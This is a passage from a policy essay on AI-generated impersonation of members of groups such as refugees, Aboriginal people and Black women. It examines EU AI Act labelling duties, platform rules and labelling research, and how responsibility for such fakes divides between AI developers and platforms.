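In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act makes some of these measures compulsory. It gives different duties to providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one for professional purposes. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) explains what each has to do:

- Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated.
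- Providers of systems that talk to people, including bots on social networks, must design them to tell people that they are AI, unless this is obvious.
- Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July, delayed other parts of the Act. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the amendment made only one change to the timing of Article 50: providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

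A code of practice published in June 2026 sets out how to meet the marking and labelling duties. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has judged the code adequate, so following it is a straightforward way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods work and may face more questions from regulators.

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI material that resembles "existing" people, places or events and falsely appears authentic. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes realistic invented people who "can plausibly exist", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Court of Justice could read the definition more narrowly and exclude invented people.

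On the Commission's reading of the Act, a new video of Jarren would probably need a visible label. His creator sells subscriptions, which suggests professional use, and the Act can apply to someone in New Zealand who posts a deepfake on the open internet. The words "digitally created" in a page description would probably not be enough, because the Commission doesn't accept disclosures that viewers can easily miss. Videos made before 2 August 2026 don't need labels.

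Text is harder to classify. If a political consultant has a model write a post about asylum in the voice of an invented refugee, he would normally have to disclose that AI wrote it, because asylum policy is a matter of public interest. The Act makes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. But the review has to include fact-checking, which an invented life story would fail, and the responsible person or organisation should be publicly identifiable, which a covert impersonator could hardly be. A product description in the voice of an invented shopkeeper usually isn't about a matter of public interest, so it wouldn't need a label, although a realistic video of her would.

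People who impersonate others for amusement may not have to disclose it, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, even when someone posts a deepfake on social media. If trolls repeated the #EndFathersDay campaign with AI-generated videos of Black women, they might not have to label the videos, but the provider of the video generator would still have to mark its output. Article 50 also covers open-source systems, but someone who publishes only a model's weights, not a complete system, has no duty to mark what other people make with them.

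The Act also doesn't distinguish genuine speakers from impostors. If a Syrian refugee uses AI to translate her account, the translation needs no mark, because the Commission treats translation as standard editing. If she uses AI to replace her face, the AI provider has to mark the video, and a charity that published it would probably have to label it as a deepfake. Viewers would then see the same kind of label on her testimony as on an invented refugee's, unless the charity added that she was real.

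Other countries are adopting similar rules. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) examined 409 laws and policies on false or harmful online information and found that recent ones increasingly concern provenance, remedies for victims and the conduct of platforms. They note that labelling rules may not directly reduce the spread of false material but could make it easier to establish who was responsible. Denmark has proposed giving people exclusive control over their own face and voice, but this wouldn't help a group whose impersonator copies no particular person.

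### What developers owe beyond labelling

Developers could let organisations complain on behalf of a group, much as King's estate complained on his behalf. An Aboriginal organisation, for example, could report a character like Jarren to the company whose model produced him. The company should investigate before acting, because no organisation speaks for everyone in a group, and some might report a real person whose opinions they disliked.

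A developer that withdraws a video generator is still responsible for the videos already in circulation. It could keep its tracing tools running and answer requests from journalists and courts, which would cost far less than continuing to generate videos. It should also make clear that failing to find a match doesn't prove a video is real, since someone may have made it with another company's model.

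Developers that profit from realistic synthetic people have a reason to help pay for verifying the accounts of real ones. They could fund independent lawyers or journalists to verify former detainees' accounts privately, so that the developers never see the detainees' names or files. A small developer that gives its model away owes less than a company with millions of paying customers, even if impersonators use both models, because it gains less and can afford less.

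## What platforms can prevent, and how responsibility divides

An AI developer may see only a request for a video of a crying shopkeeper, but the platform that hosts the video can monitor the account that posted it for months. Indicator describes a TikTok account called @michaelpuffyweave, which posted 21 times soon after it opened and mostly repeated one formula. A Black man or woman wept beneath a screenshot of an abusive comment, then the video showed a Black boy crocheting and a flower lamp for sale. The account falsely claimed that the boy had made the lamps. A viewer of one video might have felt sorry for the family, but TikTok could compare all 21 and follow the link to the shop. That comparison would have raised suspicion whether or not the footage was AI-generated.

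Platforms also have information that journalists can't get. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes invented creators who recited real creators' words, but NPR couldn't identify who ran the accounts or why. TikTok could check whether several of the accounts used the same phone or bank details. It could also see who had watched the videos, which matters if someone later wants to tell those viewers the speaker was fake.

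A platform can see less of an account's activity when the account takes payments elsewhere. Most of the synthetic influencers that Indicator found posing with celebrities didn't disclose on Instagram that they were artificial, and nearly all of them had a profile on Fanvue, where a company other than Instagram's owner handles the payments.

None of this information shows whether a speaker belongs to a group. Meta may know that subscription money from Bush Legend, the pages with the AI-generated presenter Jarren, goes to a man in New Zealand, but Aboriginal people live there too, so his location doesn't show whether he is Aboriginal. Platforms are much better placed to notice that one operator runs 30 refugee personas than to decide whether a particular speaker is a refugee.

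### Contribution, knowledge, prevention and benefit

Under the four tests applied to developers, a platform is more responsible the more it does for an account. It contributes little to the harm if it only stores a fake refugee's post, but far more if its recommendation system shows the post to a million people who never followed her. The invented shopkeeper whose video drew 6.5 million views was "Aliyahsbuckles", who sold belt buckles for about $40, four times their price on Shein, according to Shopifreaks. Most of her viewers probably saw the video because the platform recommended it, since few would have been looking for belt buckles.

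A platform may learn of a particular fake as soon as a user reports it. The report gives the platform a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof, since people also report genuine speakers they dislike.

Platforms can then withhold recommendations, stop payments or close the account. These steps are easy for a platform to take, but a genuine speaker may lose her audience and income if the platform gets it wrong, so a platform that can act quickly may still have reason to wait.

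Some platforms also profit directly. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) asked TikTok about a set of viral AI-generated videos. TikTok removed 23 of them and said that three of the accounts had made sales through TikTok Shop, its marketplace, where it normally takes a commission.

### What happened to users' reports

TikTok banned about 20 accounts in March 2026 after the BBC asked about sexualised AI-generated Black women. Most of the accounts in the BBC's investigation were on Instagram, but its owner, Meta, told the BBC only that it was investigating, according to Firstpost. The OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* attributes bans to both companies in its title, but its summary mentions bans only by TikTok. Meta told Glamour UK, which ran its own investigation, that it had removed the accounts the magazine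 identified that broke its policies, according to AfroTech, which doesn't say how many.

TikTok had received warnings before the BBC contacted it. The model Riya Ulan, for example, says she repeatedly reported the account that used her body for an invented woman. Another invented woman, Nia Noir, had a million followers, and one of her videos drew more than 160 million views before TikTok took it down.

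In a statement quoted by Atlanta Black Star, a TikTok spokesperson explained the bans by citing the company's rules against AI-generated content of "individuals used without their permission" and against promoting sexual services on other sites. An account that used an invented Black woman, not copied from any real person, to sell ordinary products would break neither rule.

User reports to Meta have failed even when the fake showed a real person. In November 2025 someone posted a fake video on Facebook showing a Scottish councillor saying that refugees are welcome even if they commit rape. She and another person reported it, but Meta's systems didn't prioritise it for human review and it stayed up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026). In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ordered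 the company to remove the video and another, AI-generated one mocking a young Muslim campaigner. The Board called Meta's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

Six weeks later, Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, reported that Meta had told users AI videos of coaches touching young athletes inappropriately didn't break its standards. Meta reversed its decision when Futurism, the site she writes for, followed up.

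In these cases, the companies could have acted on users' reports before journalists asked about the videos, because the videos hadn't changed in between. The cases probably exaggerate how much removal depends on journalists, since a fake removed within an hour of a user's report is unlikely to become news.

Platforms also can't keep up with the number of fakes if they wait for journalists to report them. Jeremy Carrasco of Riddance, the newsletter that worked with the BBC, says his team finds up to 100 accounts like Aliyahsbuckles a day.

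### What Reddit changed

404 Media reports that Reddit hid the posts of most of the Zurich researchers' accounts early on, but said it did not know about the experiment until afterwards. Reddit seems to have noticed suspicious accounts one by one without realising that they belonged to a single operation.

After the backlash, Reddit said it would do more to verify that its users were human, Social Media Today reported in 2025. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, published the details on 25 March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Permitted automated accounts now carry an "App" label, and Reddit may restrict or ban bots without one. If an account shows signs of automation, such as unusually rapid posting, Reddit may also ask its user to confirm that they are human. Users can do this with a passkey or Face ID, among other methods, according to Dataconomy.

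These checks would make another Zurich experiment harder to run but might not stop it. One of the researchers could have passed a face check for a suspicious account. Using AI to write comments also doesn't break Reddit's policy.

Huffman's stated aim is to confirm that a person is there, "not who that person is", as TechSpot quotes him. This protects a refugee who writes under a pseudonym, but it also lets a white man who passes the check go on claiming to be Black.

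### Rules on AI personas

Instagram has gone furthest in regulating invented people. Since 31 August 2026, it has required profiles that feature an AI-generated person to carry the label "AI-generated profile", according to Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*. Profiles without it may lose reach. It replaced the optional "AI creator" label, which Instagram introduced in May with a promise that it wouldn't affect recommendations (MediaPost, *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*). Instagram made the change after users complained about profiles that seemed human but weren't, according to Clarke (2026), in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*.

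TikTok is moving towards judging whole accounts and plans to test detection of those that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice or medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). It has also joined the steering committee of C2PA, the standard for provenance data. YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic synthetic footage since 2024. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) lists YouTube among seven platforms that have recently moved to limit, label or demote content made entirely by AI.

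| Platform | What it requires | What it can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | A label on realistic AI content, and permission from any real person shown | Remove videos or ban the account |
| Instagram | An "AI-generated profile" label if the profile features an AI-generated person | Limit the account's reach |
| YouTube | Disclosure of realistic AI-generated video | Add a label or penalise the creator |
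| Reddit | An "App" label on automated accounts | Restrict or ban the account |

None of these rules specifically forbids a false claim to belong to a group. A platform could interpret a general rule against impersonation as covering such a claim, as a moderator did when he argued that the Zurich accounts had broken Reddit's rule. But if Jarren's creator adds Instagram's label, he can go on presenting an Aboriginal man in ochre. Instagram's rule doesn't appear to cover an invented refugee who posts only text and has no AI-generated face. It does appear to require a real rape survivor who uses an artificial face to stay anonymous to add the same label as an impostor.

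Platforms have a good reason to avoid ruling on group identity, because their moderators would have to decide who is Aboriginal, for example. A narrower rule could avoid most such decisions by forbidding a synthetic speaker from claiming to belong to a group when no member of that group is the source of the words. It could apply only where the operator has admitted this or the account's records show it, for example by showing that one person runs 30 different "refugees".

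### What labels do to viewers

Labels seem to make people doubt AI images. In the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, a label made German Instagram users less inclined to believe that the events in AI images had happened, by about 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels worked about equally well, so people may have reacted more to the presence of a warning than to its wording.

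Belief in unlabelled images rose slightly, and the rise was about twice as large for genuine photographs as for unlabelled AI images, though that difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it suggests that an impersonator who avoids a label benefits a little when other people honestly label their AI images, but that genuine speakers benefit more.

AI labels can also make true statements less credible. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a 2026 study in which 433 people rated short science posts written by GPT-4. Some posts were accurate and others were modelled on common rumours. Participants found the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible when a notice said that software had detected AI. The researchers suggest that people may think of machines as objective, which could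 add more credibility to a bare factual claim than to a careful explanation.

The gain in credibility for false posts may not carry over to testimony, since a reputation for objectivity doesn't make an AI's invented account of fleeing Syria more believable. The loss for accurate posts is more worrying for real refugees who use AI to polish their English.

In a third experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label made no significant difference, although 92% of participants believed it. The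 data are from 2024, and people's trust in AI may have changed since.

The results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Gallegos and colleagues tested arguments, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. The German participants had to say whether an event had happened, so a warning about the picture's origin was evidence. Testimony is more like the picture because its value also depends on where it came from. An AI label on "As a refugee, I can tell you most of us came for the money" ought to make the sentence much less persuasive, but none of these experiments tested a speaker who claimed to belong to a group.

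Viewers also have to pay attention to labels. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Instagram displayed its "AI info" label more than a trillion times during 29 days in October 2024, and users clicked or otherwise acted on it more than 60 million times, or roughly once in every 17,000 displays. People can read a label without tapping it, but very few went on to find out what it meant.

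Labelling genuine material might work better than labelling only fakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, in which warnings on some false headlines made people trust the unmarked ones more. Adding a "Verified" label to true headlines removed that effect. A platform could give a similar label to a former detainee whose account a lawyer had checked, but this would make viewers warier of detainees who had no lawyer.

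### What the law requires of platforms

Lawmakers increasingly regulate platforms. Abbas and colleagues found that 38% of the laws and policies they examined from before 2016 regulated platforms, compared with 69% of those adopted between 2023 and 2025.

The EU's Digital Services Act mostly regulates how platforms moderate content. Platforms have to let people notify them of illegal content, give reasons when they restrict an account and hear appeals, which they can't decide by software alone. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights. The Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do this, which complements the labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act.

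A video of an invented refugee is usually legal, so a refugee organisation couldn't normally report it as illegal content. The organisation could appeal to the platform's own rules, which don't clearly cover false group identity, or argue that the platform had overlooked a systemic risk to refugees' equal treatment. The second argument would be much stronger if researchers had measured how much fake refugees reduce trust in real ones.

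China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require more of platforms. They cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes, and use both visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for that metadata. If they find none but detect other traces of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content.

A "suspected" label could badly hurt a genuine speaker, because the platform would be publicly casting doubt on her based on a detector's guess. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the Chinese rules also penalise labelling human-made content as AI-generated. Such a penalty could protect her from a false label, but probably not from a detention company that posts a comment calling her fake.

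### Four cases

When the impersonation is in text, the developer and the platform each have part of the evidence. In the Zurich experiment, the companies that supplied the models could have noticed the bulk drafting, while Reddit could see what the accounts posted. Reddit was better placed to act, because only it could see whether an account contradicted itself and who had replied. But developers bear much of the blame for any life story their models invented unprompted.

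Platforms have a greater advantage with re-skinned videos, which put an invented face on a real person's body, because they often host the original. They could compare movements and speech in new uploads with those in older ones, much as they already check for copyrighted music. Josephine, the creator in Sierra Leone, had posted her dance almost four years before the copy appeared.

Exact matching would miss some copies. According to Black Enterprise, the makers often build their characters from content scraped from real Black women. Sarah Armstrong-Smith, a cybersecurity expert, told Glamour UK that the makers keep enough of a real person's look and personality to be convincing, but make the result synthetic enough to try to avoid claims of identity theft or copyright infringement. The developer of a face-swapping tool also has a duty. It receives the source footage, so it could require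 evidence that the person shown has consented.

A platform that openly sells avatars can't blame anyone else for their misuse. 404 Media's *TikTok Introduces AI Avatars for Ads* describes Symphony, a TikTok tool that gives advertisers stock avatars based on real people. Suppose an advertiser had one of these avatars claim to be a single mother whose food benefits had run out, when the woman it was based on might never have received benefits. TikTok would have supplied the avatar and earned money from the advert, and it could have checked the script before showing the advert.

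Meta was in a similar position with Liv, its invented Black mother. According to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), users said they couldn't report Meta's AI characters, including Liv and the 27 other personas that Meta eventually removed. Courts may come to treat such output as the company's own. Abbas and colleagues report that in May 2026 a Munich court held in preliminary proceedings that Google could be directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, though Google is appealing.

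After a developer releases an open-weight model, the platform may be the only company still able to act. It can look for linked accounts and limit their reach. The developer's main duties come before release, when it decides what to publish and how hard a watermark should be to remove.

### Who should carry the main duty

The main argument for placing responsibility on developers is that they can act before a fake is made. A safeguard in one popular video generator works across every platform, including private messaging groups that no moderator reads. Early prevention matters more for credibility than for many other harms, because exposing a fake refugee afterwards may make people doubt the next real one.

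The argument for holding platforms responsible is that a fake refugee harms real refugees only once she has an audience. The platform is also easier to identify than the developer of the AI tool, because anyone who complains about a video knows where they saw it. Five of the videos that TBIJ reviewed appeared to carry the watermark of Google's generator Veo, but in most cases it was unclear which tool the makers had used.

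The case for holding platforms responsible is stronger once an account is running, so they should be mainly responsible for investigating it, limiting it and repairing the damage. Developers should be mainly responsible for what their models invent unprompted, for bulk impersonation on their own services and for making their output traceable.

Sharing duties gives each company someone else to blame. When Meta introduced its "AI info" labels, it added them if it detected an industry-standard marker or the uploader disclosed the use of AI. If an AI developer left out the marker and the impersonator didn't disclose, Meta could blame both of them for the missing label, and the developer could answer that it hadn't published anything.

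One remedy is to give the AI developer and the platform independent duties. The developer would have to answer promptly when the platform asked whether one of the developer's models had made a video. The platform would have to review a well-supported report by a deadline, even if the developer hadn't answered.

A tougher remedy would let a wronged person claim the full loss from either company and leave the two companies to divide the bill, as courts sometimes do when two factories pollute the same river. Neither company would then gain by blaming the other. But small developers might stop releasing open models, and platforms might delete every account that looked suspicious, including some that belong to genuine speakers.

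### Correction, appeal and compensation

Platforms know which accounts watched a fake video, so unlike newspapers, they can send a correction only to those viewers. This would avoid alarming people who had never heard of fake refugees. To avoid spreading more suspicion, the correction should also direct viewers to genuine speakers and, if anyone knows the figure, include how many apparent refugees are real.

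Genuine speakers need a quick way to reverse the decision when a platform mistakes them for fakes. Meta's AI moderation has deleted accounts by mistake, and the only way to appeal is often through more AI, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). People who think Instagram has wrongly penalised them for lacking the new label can appeal through its Account Status dashboard. In a study described by LSE, creators criticised that dashboard as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often the dashboard fails.

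A human reviewer should handle these appeals quickly. A former detainee who loses her account during an inspection of the detention centre gains little from getting it back a month later. If the platform wrongly labelled her account as AI-generated, it should also tell the people who saw the label that it was wrong.

Compensation is harder because it is often unclear who lost what. Ulan can point to the video that used her body, but a real Black shop owner can't show which customers stayed away because they had heard about Aliyahsbuckles. Only about 6% of the binding laws that Abbas and colleagues classified provide remedies centred on victims, and these protect identifiable individuals. In the United States, a claim against a platform would be harder still, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users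 post.

Developers and platforms could instead give up what they earned from the impersonation. If 1% of Jarren's nearly 200,000 followers paid $2.99 a month, the pages would bring in almost $6,000 a month. Nobody has published the true figure, but Meta should know what subscribers paid. When it closes such an account, it could offer refunds and spend any money it still holds on work by real Aboriginal presenters. Aboriginal organisations should choose the recipients, because Meta is no better qualified than Jarren's creator to decide who speaks for Aboriginal people.
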